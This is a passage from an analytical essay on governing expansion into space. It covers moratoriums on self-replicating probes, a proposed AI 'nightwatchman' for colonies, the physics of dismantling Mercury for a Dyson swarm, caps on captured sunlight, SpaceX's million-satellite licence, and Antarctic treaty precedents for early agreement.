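The last few per cent of each copy matter most here, because whoever supplies those parts could stop the growth at any time. If the factory makes 96% of each copy by mass and imports the rest, a 100-ton copy needs four tons from Earth, and twenty doublings would need about four million tons. A factory that made everything would need no deliveries. The factory could also depend on Earth for information. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) describes an option in which workers on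 Earth direct the lunar machines and supply much of the information they need, so the copying would stop if the workers stopped sending instructions.

Even a licensed lunar factory would bring a self-replicating probe closer to being built, because running the factory would test most of the probe's payload. Freitas suggested a full rehearsal in our solar system, which would produce free starprobes but use up local material. Banning lunar factories for this reason would be excessive, since they have many ordinary uses. Inspectors could instead require anything launched from the site to pass the same checks as a launch from Earth.

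The hardest case for a moratorium is the seed ship, which might carry frozen embryos, or only the data for making people, along with robots to build them a home. Its owners might only want a refuge in case Earth is destroyed. But a ship that can found a self-sufficient colony can also found one that builds more ships. Armstrong and Sandberg count even a crewed ship with a factory aboard as a von Neumann probe.

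The draft rule would ban the seed ship, whatever its owners intended. This would seriously restrict people who wanted to escape a government or live by their own beliefs, some of whom might have excellent reasons to leave. During the moratorium, they could still settle elsewhere in the solar system, but they could not move permanently beyond anyone's reach, which is why some of them would want to leave.

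### The nightwatchman

Forethought's nightwatchman proposal of August 2026 would eventually let such ships leave under guard. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does little else. The guard has to travel with the settlers because a distant government could only punish them long after the damage, and nobody could punish a colony that had destroyed everything.

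The nightwatchman would enforce a short code against seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. To keep its power over the colony, it would monitor heavy industry and check any new superintelligence. It would also audit how people used computing power and stop any departing probe that broke limits on racing.

The guard could also make long-distance trade possible. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run computations that Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheated, Earl wouldn't find out for about two million years. A nightwatchman at each end could check the work and enforce the deal.

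Armstrong and Sandberg described something similar in 2013. They wrote that a dominant group that wanted to stop others from escaping might send "police probes" ahead to cover most of the universe. Sending them would be the kind of grab that a moratorium is meant to prevent, even if the probes left everything untouched. Forethought's guards would go only where settlers went, which is an improvement, but someone would still have to write the guards' rules first.

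Because the scheme would lock in a code, Forethought's essay describes two kinds of possible mistake. If the code banned too much, it could stop moral and social progress, and the essay calls it fortunate that no past government could fix its laws permanently. If it banned too little, people would find ways around it. Legitimate authorities could send updates, for instance after a vote or the discovery of a new danger, but an update would take tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. Anyone who could forge an update would also control every colony that received it.

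Forethought suggests using different guard designs that enforce the same code, so that a shared bug can't disable every guard at once. But more designs mean more chances that one is faulty. If each design independently has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, a single design used everywhere has a 1% chance of failing everywhere. With 100 designs, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. Different designs would be much safer against a local tyranny, because most colonies would survive it, but worse against vacuum decay, where one failure could kill everybody.

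The guard might also have to watch every large industrial site in a star system, and some people would find life under such extensive surveillance less free and less worth living, even if the guard rarely intervened. Forethought proposes varying the strictness, so that a few people might get away with not paying taxes but nobody could experiment with vacuum decay. If the guards eventually switched themselves off, nothing would stop a cruel colony from causing suffering within its own galaxy.

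Stone (2026) discusses a milder version in which the monitors have little power and mainly alert other people to danger. This would be less frightening to live under, and a forged update would do less damage. But it would work only where help could arrive in time, so it might suit a cluster of settlements around one star much better than a lone colony.

The essay supports the scheme only if there are guarantees that the guards would enforce only the narrow code, and it predicts that people will eventually be able to build AI with provable limits of this kind. Nobody can do so now, so the scheme gives no reason to allow an early launch. The scheme would also need a moratorium that held until the guards were ready, because a single replicating probe launched without a guard could fill a galaxy with unguarded colonies.

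## Limits on dismantling planets and capturing the Sun's energy

A ban on interstellar probes would not stop machines in the solar system from taking Mercury apart and capturing most of the Sun's light. One proposed limit would leave seven eighths of the solar system untouched. It suits an economy that grows at today's pace, but not one that doubles every year. A cap on how much sunlight can be captured looks more promising, because even a very strict one would leave people millions of times more energy than they use now.

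### How to take Mercury apart

Each collector in a Dyson swarm follows its own orbit around the Sun instead of forming part of a solid shell, so the structure doesn't need to be strong. *How to Build a Dyson Swarm* describes two ways of using the light. Collectors could beam power to one another and to Earth, or millions of mirrors could focus light onto a smaller number of collectors.

Mercury is the usual choice of raw material because it is close to the Sun, has weak gravity and no atmosphere, and is about 70% metal. Its mass is 3.3 × 10^23 kg, about an eighteenth of Earth's. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that half of this mass, made into mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would be enough to surround the Sun with a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

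They might need far less. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame, and the film alone would use only about a thousandth of Mercury. The source list for a video by Kurzgesagt, an educational channel, puts the figure at a hundred quintillion tonnes, about 30% of the planet.

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10^30 joules, or about 80 minutes of the Sun's total output. That much energy isn't available at the start, so in Armstrong and Sandberg's model the swarm of solar collectors powers its own growth. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use a tenth of the power to throw material into space, and after five years that material has become new collectors, which beam power back to the planet.

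The feedback is very strong. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. At the model's efficiency of one third, a square metre of collector supplies 3,000 watts, of which 300 go into lifting. Lifting a kilogram takes nine million joules, so that square metre lifts about a tonne a year, enough for roughly 134 square metres of new collector. With the five-year delay, the yearly growth rate λ satisfies

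λe^(5λ) = 134

This gives a λ of about 0.98, so the swarm doubles every eight or nine months, even though each collector takes five years to build. In the full model, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. At that pace, a one-year head start in a two-way race would give the leader about 73% of the final total.

Heat is the most serious problem with this schedule. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticises this part of the plan, and Armstrong and Sandberg themselves worry about how to cool the planet's core. In the schedule's last four years, the machines would use about 1.4 × 10^23 watts. If the nine tenths of that power not used for lifting became heat on Mercury, the planet's surface would reach about 13,000 K, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

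Builders could instead refine the metal in orbit. If that cut the waste heat on the planet to a tenth of the lifting energy, and the machines could work at 1,000 K, dismantling Mercury would take more than a thousand years. But heat would begin to slow the work only once the swarm was already delivering about a millionth of the Sun's output, so this limit might preserve most of the planet without preventing one actor from outgrowing everyone else.

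### What nobody could put back

Mercury's craters preserve a record of about four billion years of the solar system's history. Miners would destroy that record long before they had used much of the planet's mass. Roughly 98% of Mercury would remain four years before miners finished dismantling it, so people who judged the danger by how much was left would recognize the danger far too late.

A large swarm would also reduce the sunlight reaching Earth. If evenly spread collectors caught 1% of the Sun's light, Earth would receive 1% less. That would cool the planet by about 0.6°C, before counting the response of ice and clouds or the infrared heat from the collectors. A complete swarm would leave Earth dark. Its infrared heat might keep the planet from freezing, but crops couldn't grow without visible light. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so the builders of a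 very large swarm couldn't avoid shading Earth just by tilting the collectors' orbits, though they could leave gaps in the swarm.

The shading would be reversible, since the owner could move the collectors. But everyone else would need the owner to agree, and an owner with most of the available power would have little to fear from refusing. This is probably the worst of the three losses, because it could make the other two impossible to prevent.

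### Leaving seven eighths alone

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that while economic growth stays exponential, humanity should use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable material. The limit covers all generations together. People could visit and study the other seven eighths, but not use them as a resource.

They chose an eighth as the limit because three more doublings would use up everything. They want to leave enough time to stop, and they think people are bad at noticing exponential growth until it is nearly over. They reject a limit of a sixteenth or less because a small error in the growth rate would make a forecast that far ahead badly wrong, and people might dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

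Their calculation uses iron, and they estimate that the asteroid belt holds about a billion billion tonnes of it. An eighth of that is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of 82 billion tonnes, and a millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings. World iron production has grown by 3.5% a year since 1800, doubling roughly every 20 years. If a space economy grew at that rate, it would reach an eighth of the belt's iron in about 400 years and all of it 60 years later. The calculation in effect assumes that space mining starts at the scale of today's iron industry, but nobody mines anything in space yet.

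The margin shrinks in proportion to the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Time to reach one eighth | Time left after that |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years (2% growth) | 700 years | 105 years |
| 20 years (3.5% growth) | 400 years | 60 years |
| 7.3 years (10% growth) | 146 years | 22 years |
| 1 year | 20 years | 3 years |
| 1 month | 20 months | 3 months |

Finding more material would extend growth only briefly. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much as the asteroid belt, but at 3.5% growth it would last only about another 60 years.

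For a general version of the rule, let *T* be the time people need to stop and *D* the doubling time. The limit should then be

2^(−T/D)

If people need 60 years to stop growth and the economy doubles every 20 years, the limit is one eighth. If the economy doubled every year and people still needed 60 years, the limit for the whole asteroid belt would be under three tonnes of rock. No government would accept that, so a rule for fast growth would have to limit the growth rate or require a way to stop growth within months. Elvis and Milligan would drop the one-eighth limit if people had a reliable way to stop growth.

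The rule also might not save Mercury, because Elvis and Milligan would let restraint in one place offset heavy use in another. They would measure planets by surface area and asteroids by mass. Mercury has only about 7% of the combined surface area of Mercury, Venus, Mars and the seven largest moons, so people could dismantle it completely and stay below the one-eighth limit. Elvis and Milligan say that unique places may need stronger protection, but that would take a separate rule.

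The one-eighth rule limits the use of materials but not of sunlight, which is a bigger gap. Elvis and Milligan remark that a Dyson sphere "may be out of reach" with an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron. That seems true of anything built from heavy girders. But the same iron, rolled into Armstrong and Sandberg's thin film, would cover more than a third of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, so one actor could obey the rule and still take a third of the Sun's light.

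### A cap of one millionth

The obvious repair is to limit sunlight directly. Forethought lists a ban above a set quantity among its options without choosing a number, so take one millionth of the Sun's output as an example:

| | Power in watts | How the cap compares |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | One millionth of it |
| The cap | 3.8 × 10^20 | |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | About 2,200 times as much |
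| Present human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | About 19 million times as much |

Shared equally among eight billion people, the cap would allow each person about 48 gigawatts, roughly the output of 48 large nuclear reactors. Energy use could double 24 times before reaching the cap, which would take more than 700 years at 2.3% annual growth, or 24 years if use doubled every year.

One asteroid about 60 km across could supply enough material to build collectors up to the cap, even with the half-millimetre sheet, so no planet would need to be dismantled. If evenly spread, the collectors would dim Earth's sunlight by about a millionth, far less than the Sun's output varies over its 11-year cycle.

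The cap should apply to the light that collectors intercept rather than their electrical output. Inspectors can calculate intercepted light from a collector's area and its distance from the Sun, while an owner could easily misreport the electricity it produces. An actor that reached the cap might turn to fusion, so the rule would eventually have to cover other large power sources.

A total cap does little to prevent concentration of power. If one company claimed the whole allowance first, latecomers would have no legal way to catch up, so a total cap alone could be worse for them than no cap. In principle, a second limit on how much of the allowance any one holder could have would fix this.

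### A million satellites

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, applied in January 2026 to put up to a million satellites in orbit around Earth as data centres. It applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links in the US. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company as calling the satellites the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star.

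The FCC approved the constellation, named Starmind, on 25 November 2026. It had received more than 1,500 public comments, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). The American Astronomical Society, which had asked the FCC to refuse, said it was "dismayed". Ziady reports in *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres* that the society expects the satellites to be extremely bright and warns of pollution from so many launches and re-entries. About 16,700 working satellites are in orbit today.

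The FCC's approval of SpaceX's million-satellite plan covers only backup radio links and emergency control of the satellites, according to TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world*. SpaceX must also file a final plan for avoiding debris before it deploys anything above 600 km. It must put the first satellite into service by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and all of them by 2040, or lose the authorisation, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). Like the ITU's milestones, these deadlines work against interim restraint by pushing the holder to expand quickly.

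Starmind would still be far below the cap. Each satellite's panels would produce up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, so a million satellites would produce at most 250 gigawatts. That is just over 1% of the energy people use now. The cap is about 1.5 billion times Starmind's maximum output. People on Earth would also make the satellites, so the constellation would lack the feedback that makes the Mercury plan fast.

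SpaceX's constellation may never reach even that size. The company told investors that the technology was "unproven" and might not be commercially viable, although CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* says it expects to start deploying as early as 2028. Blue Origin, the space company founded by Jeff Bezos, has proposed a rival system of up to 51,600 satellites, which the FCC hasn't yet decided on. Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who thinks such centres aren't economical because launches cost too much and cooling is too hard.

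Both applications went to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which could consider radio interference and debris. No agency, including the FCC, is responsible for deciding how much of the Sun's light a company may take.

Plans for the Moon are also becoming more definite. After the Artemis II mission flew astronauts around it in April 2026, NASA published a "Moon Base User's Guide" on the work needed for a permanent presence. Wiles (2026) reviews the guide for an art magazine in *The dark side of living on the moon*. NASA had already awarded SpaceX more than $4 billion in contracts for lunar landings, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, Februrary 2026* (2026). None of this approaches planetary engineering, but a base with its own mines and power plants would give its owner practice at much of what a larger project needs.

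### A public say, and the case against limits

The philosopher Ben Bramble objects that space agencies and companies are deciding what the Moon is for without any sustained democratic debate. In *We are preparing to transform the moon and Mars*, a Guardian article written soon after the Artemis II crew returned, he praises the mission as a technical achievement but says the plans behind it are the first steps in transforming another world, and that these steps are neither small nor reversible.

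Bramble's complaint about consultation is much easier to accept than his own programme. In BBC Sky at Night Magazine's interview *Lunacy! This philosopher says the new Space Race to conquer the Moon*, he says he would keep funding telescopes and robotic missions but opposes mining, settlement, tourism and military activity. In *Lunacy*, a review of Bramble's book of the same name, Foust (2026) quotes him as wanting all new activities in the "short to medium term" to be purely scientific and run jointly by governments. Foust calls this as unrealistic as a city of a million people on Mars within 25 years, and says it would probably rule out communications and navigation satellites. The point about satellites seems a little unfair, since Bramble is writing about new activities, but replacing an old satellite could well count as one.

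If the public had a say, it might also disagree with Bramble. He distrusts technology for deflecting asteroids because someone could misuse it, yet Foust notes that planetary defence gets very strong support in polls about space. In a public dialogue on space published by the Royal Society, British participants strongly supported a single international authority in which every country had a voice, but doubted that countries would cooperate. This is some evidence that people would accept shared rules, though a set of workshops in one country can't establish what people worldwide think.

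The disagreement is partly about what deserves protection. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a conservationist view in which people owe duties to planets and moons themselves. Elvis and Milligan argue instead from duties to future people, so even people who don't think a dead planet matters in itself can support a limit based on their argument.

The most hostile critics of limits expect any international authority to become a planning bureau. In a Townhall opinion piece, *Socialism Has Never Worked Anywhere on Earth* (2026), Rainer Zitelmann attacks the ethicist James Schwartz for proposing that a UN panel approve each mine and share out the proceeds. Schwartz imagines an entrepreneur who wants to carve a kilometre-tall statue of himself from lunar ice, and argues that somebody should be able to stop him even if he pays. Zitelmann sees this as officials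 claiming to know better than millions of entrepreneurs and customers.

This is a reasonable objection to a panel that judges what people do with resources. It applies much less to a cap on sunlight, because the entrepreneur could still use his allowance for statues. Zitelmann himself says there is nothing fundamentally wrong with regulation and wants a clear legal framework for competition. Such a framework could include a fixed total and a limit for each holder.

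Others doubt that governments could agree on any such body. The planetary scientist Adriana Ocampo Uria has proposed a UN council that could settle disputes over resources and choose areas to preserve. Isaacman, NASA's administrator, opposes it because people already struggle to agree on the main questions on Earth, according to the Russian news site Podmoskovye Segodnya's summary of a column by Mark Whittington in The Hill. Whittington would rather expand the Artemis Accords. That might be quicker, but the Accords allow resource extraction and set no limit on it, so their members would still have to choose one.

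Limits can also cause problems long before anyone reaches them. If investors expected a cap to tighten, they might put less money into ordinary space industry, and a badly measured limit could block a mine that harmed nobody. With room for 24 doublings, the effect on investment should be small if the cap stayed fixed. But if a government could cut the cap to a billionth in a bad year, companies would have a good reason to build as fast as possible beforehand.

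## Why agreement is easier before exploitation is feasible

A cap on sunlight or a ban on probes would cost the leader in space industry far more than anyone else, so a government that knew its own companies would lead would have little reason to accept one. Several writers therefore want governments to agree now, while nobody knows who the leader will be. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. No government knows which country will first be able to exploit space on a large scale.
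2. Each would rather have a guaranteed share than gamble on getting everything or nothing.
3. No industry yet earns money from these resources, so nobody lobbies hard to keep them open.
4. A fair rule therefore costs each government little, and they may all accept it.

Some of this is uncertain even today. The US leads the world in launches, so its officials may already expect to win, although a lead in rockets might not matter much if a rival got much better AI. The space industry also already spends tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, according to Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*. That is still a small amount, and most of it presumably concerns launches, satellites and government contracts rather than resources in the asteroid belt.

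### From Rawls to real uncertainty

In a thought experiment, the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own talents, wealth or place in society. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) explains that nobody behind this "veil of ignorance" could design the rules in their own favour. Real negotiators, however, know whom they represent.

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan relied instead on uncertainty that people actually have. A dairy farmer will fight a cut in the support price of milk because he knows what it would cost him. He might still back a general rule against government interference in all prices, since he can't easily tell whether he would gain or lose from it over the years. Brennan and Buchanan call this a veil of uncertainty. People behind it mostly try to avoid disaster, so they tend to accept rules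 they could live with whatever position they ended up in.

This uncertainty makes agreement more likely, but may not make it unanimous. In Brennan and Buchanan's theory, the test of a rule is whether everyone could have agreed to it. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of their book, calls it an open question whether uncertainty can produce that much agreement. The UN's space committee has the same difficulty in practice, because any one member can block a text.

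A long time horizon helps parties agree. The legal scholar Vermeule (2001) notes that people deciding for distant descendants may be unable to favour them, because they can't predict who those descendants will be. For example, an American official writing rules for the year 2300 doesn't know whether the US will still exist then or whether it will lead.

Uncertainty about who will gain makes it easier to agree on a rule, but it helps interim restraint less than a permanent rule, because governments are most uncertain about who will gain from rules that are general and long-lasting. A government can guess who will lead over the next five years much better than over the next century. However, a short rule requires the likely leader to give up less. Governments could also agree today on a rule that only takes effect later, since they are less sure who will be ahead by then.

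### A bargain between two states

Suppose two states compete for the solar system's resources, and each values a share *s* of them at √*s*. A quarter of the resources is then worth half as much as all of them. If the states race, the winner takes everything, and the first state wins with probability *p*.

The race is worth *p* to the first state, so it will accept a share only if √*s* is at least *p*. The second state gets the rest, and will accept only if √(1 − *s*) is at least 1 − *p*. Both therefore prefer a deal to a race when

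p² ≤ s ≤ 1 − (1 − p)²

| First state's chance of winning | Shares for it that both would accept | Would it accept half? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% to 75% | Yes |
| 60% | 36% to 84% | Yes |
| 70% | 49% to 91% | Yes, just |
| 80% | 64% to 96% | No |
| 90% | 81% to 99% | No |
| 99% | 98% to 99.99% | No |

When the odds are even, an equal split is worth about 0.71 to each state, compared with 0.5 from racing. Once one state's chance of winning rises above about 71%, it would rather race than take half. At 90%, a deal is still possible, but only if the leader gets between 81% and 99% of the resources. So waiting makes an agreement more unequal, but it becomes impossible only when the leader is certain to win and has no reason to give anything away.

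MacAskill applies the same logic to a deal in which China lets the US lead on AI in return for a share of the benefits. He says in his Forethought essay that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. The guaranteed 80% is worth 0.89 by the square-root formula, and the gamble is worth 0.8.

The result depends heavily on how states value what they get. If half the resources are worth exactly half as much as all of them, neither state gains by avoiding the gamble, but both could still gain by avoiding the waste of a race. If racing wasted a fifth of the resources, each state would expect, on average, 40% of the original total at even odds, and both would prefer any split that gave each more than that.

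It would be much harder to reach a deal with a government that wanted to dominate its rival. If it valued a share at *s*², half the solar system would be worth only a quarter as much as all of it. At even odds of winning everything, it would demand 71%, so two such governments could never agree. For ordinary purposes, though, extra resources lose value even faster than the square root implies, since even a millionth of the Sun's output is vastly more energy than people use now. A deal is therefore likely if governments mainly want to be rich and safe rather than to rule.

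Confidence can also prevent a deal. If both states think they have an 80% chance of winning a race, each will demand a 64% share. Those demands add up to 128%, so the states will race even though their estimates can't both be right. An equal split works only if neither state puts its own chance of winning above 71%.

Agreement also depends on what people mean by a fair rule. The US has about 4% of the world's population, so equal shares per person would give Americans 4% of the resources. Under the square-root formula, that share is worth 0.2, so the US would refuse it unless it thought its chance of winning was below 20%. China, with about 17% of the population, would refuse if it put its chance above 41%. Even if nobody could tell which of them would win, the two likeliest leaders could agree to split space between them and still reject equal shares for everyone. A restraint that leaves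 the division undecided is therefore easier to sign than a division, though each government would still try to guess what the later decision would give it.

### Antarctica

The Antarctic agreements are the best historical case for acting early. By the 1950s, Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and Britain had claimed parts of the continent. Some claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The US and the Soviet Union recognised none of them. Beck, a historian of Antarctic politics, cites John Heap, a British official who worked on the region for nearly thirty years. Heap thought "fear of chaos" over the claims was a principal reason for the treaty that followed.

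Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. Under its central provision, Article IV (United Nations text of *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1959), no state gives up its claim or has to recognise another's. While the treaty is in force, no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does in Antarctica can strengthen its case. Chile could therefore sign without telling its voters that it had surrendered territory, and the US could sign without accepting that Chile owned any. Building a new base didn't gain a state any land, so states had much less reason to race.

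The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and lets inspectors from any voting member go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. The voting members, called Consultative Parties, are the original twelve and any later members that do substantial research there. By June 2026 there were 29 voting and 29 non-voting members, according to Walters (2026), in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*.

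The negotiators left minerals out of the Antarctic Treaty. Interest in Antarctic oil grew in the 1970s, and in 1977 the Consultative Parties urged companies to hold off while governments worked on rules for mining. Nobody broke this voluntary interim restraint, but nobody had found a deposit worth exploiting. In June 1988, after six years of negotiation, governments adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions.

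The minerals convention could take effect only if every state with a claim in Antarctica joined. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced on 22 May 1989 that Australia would not sign. In August, France joined Australia in proposing a ban on mining instead. Two oil spills that year, one of them off Antarctica, had helped turn the public against the convention, and it never took effect.

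Governments then negotiated the ban in under a year and adopted it on 4 October 1991. The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991, Centre for International Law text) prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research (Article 7). The exception leaves some room for surveys that would also help a miner. The protocol took effect only in January 1998, after all 26 states that had been Consultative Parties in 1991 had ratified it. A space industry that doubled every year would have grown more than 60-fold between the protocol's adoption and its entry into force.

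Many people think the Antarctic mining ban expires in 2048. In fact it has no end date, but from 2048 any Consultative Party can call a conference to review the protocol. The Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 25* reproduces the rules for lifting the ban at such a conference:

| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Adoption | A majority of the parties, including three quarters of the 1991 Consultative Parties (20 of 26) |
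| Content | A binding system for deciding whether to allow mining, and on what conditions |
| Entry into force | Ratification by three quarters of the Consultative Parties (22 of today's 29), including all 26 from 1991 |
| If it hasn't taken effect after three years | Any party may leave the protocol on two years' notice |

Each of the 26 therefore keeps a veto over lifting the ban, but a veto could eventually lead others to withdraw. The US insisted on this right to withdraw during the negotiations. Withdrawal is still slow, because a state that wants to mine must first persuade most of the others to adopt an amendment, and then wait at least five years. If industry in space doubled every month, it would double 60 times in five years, more than the 44 doublings needed to go from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output.

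Antarctica's history supports the idea that governments agree more easily before anyone can profit. It gives much less support to the idea that they agree because they do not know who would gain most. Australia claims about 42% of the continent and would have had a strong position in any mining system, yet it led the campaign for a mining ban. Fear of conflict seems to explain the Antarctic Treaty, while environmental concern seems to explain the ban. Governments have not yet had to uphold the ban when a mine would clearly make money.

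### Krill, and who benefits from a veto

Agreement has been hard to reach in the seas around Antarctica, where exploitation is already profitable. Companies there catch krill, small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. An international commission of 27 members manages the fishing by consensus. In 2009 it promised a network of protected areas. The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* (2026) reports that only two exist and that the latest meeting produced no new rules for krill. It was the tenth year in a row without a new protected area, according to Heath's *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (2026).

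Profit is probably only part of the explanation. The members also disagree about other things, and some want more protection. China, for instance, proposed a protected area in East Antarctica this year.

The krill talks and the minerals talks both needed everyone's agreement, but no mining went ahead after Australia rejected the minerals convention, while boats keep fishing when the fishing commission fails to agree. A veto preserves whatever happens without a deal. In space, the American reading of existing law lets companies extract resources without a new agreement, so a veto at the UN mostly helps whoever wants to extract them. If a rule made restraint the default, those who want to extract resources would be the ones who needed agreement.

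### Early agreements that failed

Agreeing early has often not been enough. Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe in 1494, but France and England were not part of the agreement and sent ships anyway.

In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Nobody could do this accurately yet, and an American delegate had asked for the time limit because future aircraft might prove decisive in war. By the time governments met to renew the ban in 1907, airships and aeroplanes were flying. Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan didn't sign the renewal, and in 1911 Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya. This is probably the most discouraging precedent for a moratorium on probes, because the ban lost its most important signatories almost as soon as the technology worked.

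The Moon Agreement came decades before anyone could mine the Moon, yet no country able to launch people into space joined it. The Antarctic Treaty froze governments' dispute over territory and let them keep their legal positions, while the Moon Agreement committed them to a future system for sharing the benefits of the Moon's resources. The US had already landed twelve astronauts there and could expect to lead, so it had more to lose from such a promise than most countries.

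The negotiations over seabed mining are mixed evidence that agreement is easier before exploitation is feasible. Industrial countries accepted the mining rules in 1994, when low metal prices had made mining look distant, but the US still stayed out.

### When nobody is paying attention

The main objection to acting early is that nobody important will take part. MacAskill complains that the relevant parties don't seriously discuss how to govern expansion into space. This weakens the case for early agreement, because Brennan and Buchanan's argument assumes a chooser who knows what is at stake and is unsure only about his own position. A diplomat who thinks star travel is absurd hasn't weighed the stakes. He may let a clause through because it seems harmless, but his successors will have little reason to honour it once that means giving up something valuable.

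Inattention also produces vague rules. The Outer Space Treaty won wide support partly by leaving "appropriation" undefined. MacAskill points out that it keeps referring to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the rest of the solar system were an afterthought, although it contains vastly more resources than the Moon. A state that later gained the means to exploit those resources could also leave the treaty.

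Forethought is running a six-month fellowship on space governance with three full-time scholars, but it is much less confident that the subject matters now than that its other projects do. Space might become relevant only late in an intelligence explosion, when AI may already have determined who is in charge.

The usual reply is that governments lose little by preparing early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much preparation does little harm if it proves unnecessary, and that governments that wait for certainty will act too late. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above one half, and think it could easily start in the next ten years. Their argument supports small measures even if the probability is much lower. It is weaker for a major new treaty, which would take years to negotiate and use up goodwill that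 governments may need for more urgent problems.

MacAskill's suggestion of adding small clauses to new laws and treaties suits the period before exploitation is feasible. A clause that made travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement could change the default, even if hardly anyone noticed it at the time. A government that wanted to launch would then have to persuade the others or openly break the rule. But such a clause would probably not stop a determined leader on its own.

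A serious agreement would be easiest to reach after governments started taking the subject seriously but before they knew who would win. That period might be very short. Forethought imagines heads of state learning from AI advisers how much space resources matter, during negotiations about the world after superintelligence. By then one side might already put its chances of winning at 90%.

Governments could make better use of a brief opportunity for agreement if somebody had already done the preparatory work. The Antarctic mining ban took less than a year to negotiate, but the same governments had just spent six years arguing about mining. Forethought proposes a think tank on AI and space, partly to build up expertise in advance.

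## How a restraint would start, be reviewed and end

If governments agreed early, their rule might exist for decades before anyone could break it. They would have to decide when it took effect, how often to review it and who could end it. They could easily get the timing wrong, because treaties take years and a self-copying industry might double every few months.

### A date, a trigger or a limit

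A restraint that began on a fixed date would require no measurements to trigger it, and no company could dispute that the date had arrived. But whoever picked the date would have to guess when large-scale industry in space will become possible, and informed guesses differ by decades.

MacAskill's two triggers, an intelligence explosion or a space economy 1% of the size of Earth's, make that guess unnecessary. Governments that expect neither could sign without expecting to give anything up.

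Statisticians would have to measure the 1%. New Space Economy's *The Rise of Artificial Superintelligence and the Future of the Space Economy* (2024) cites a projection that the space economy will more than triple by 2040, to over $1 trillion. If world output grew by 3% a year until then, 1% of it would be about $1.6 trillion, so the space economy would still be below the trigger. At the same growth rates, it would reach the trigger in the early 2050s.

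In a boom it would fire sooner, but statistics arrive late. Suppose the space economy passes 1% while Earth's output stays flat, and governments see the figure a year later:

| Doubling time of the space economy | Its size when the figure comes out, compared with Earth's | Time from 1% until it equals Earth's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1% | 33 years |
| 1 year | 2% | 6.6 years |
| 6 months | 4% | 3.3 years |
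| 3 months | 16% | 20 months |
| 1 month | 41 times as large | 7 months |

A threshold set as a percentage of Earth's economy also fails if Earth's economy grows as fast as the space economy. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, expects AI to bring double-digit and even triple-digit yearly growth. If the space economy started at 0.3% of Earth's and both doubled every year, then after ten years the space economy would be about three times the size of today's world economy. The restraint would still not have started, because the space economy would still be 0.3% of Earth's.

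A fixed amount of power would work better as the trigger. Governments could start the restraint when collectors in space produce as much power as people use today. That is 80 times the maximum output of the million satellites SpaceX has permission to launch, but a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. Inspectors could also estimate the collectors' output by looking at them, without asking anyone for accounts.

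It is much harder to say when an intelligence explosion has begun, because at first it might consist only of software improving inside a company's data centres. MacAskill thinks a country would find it very hard to hide a sudden acceleration from its rivals' spies. That may be true, but a government that detected one might not want to reveal how it knew. The trigger would be easiest to check under Plan A, because auditors from both countries would watch nearly all the AI chips and could probably settle the question. But the deal would already be holding AI back by then, so the trigger would matter least in that case. Everyone can see new chip factories and power stations, but they might appear too late to give much warning.

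MacAskill predicts in an essay for Forethought that widespread space settlement will happen perhaps only a few years after people realise it is coming. Governments could hardly negotiate and ratify a treaty in that time, so a trigger is useful only if it activates a text that legislatures have already approved.

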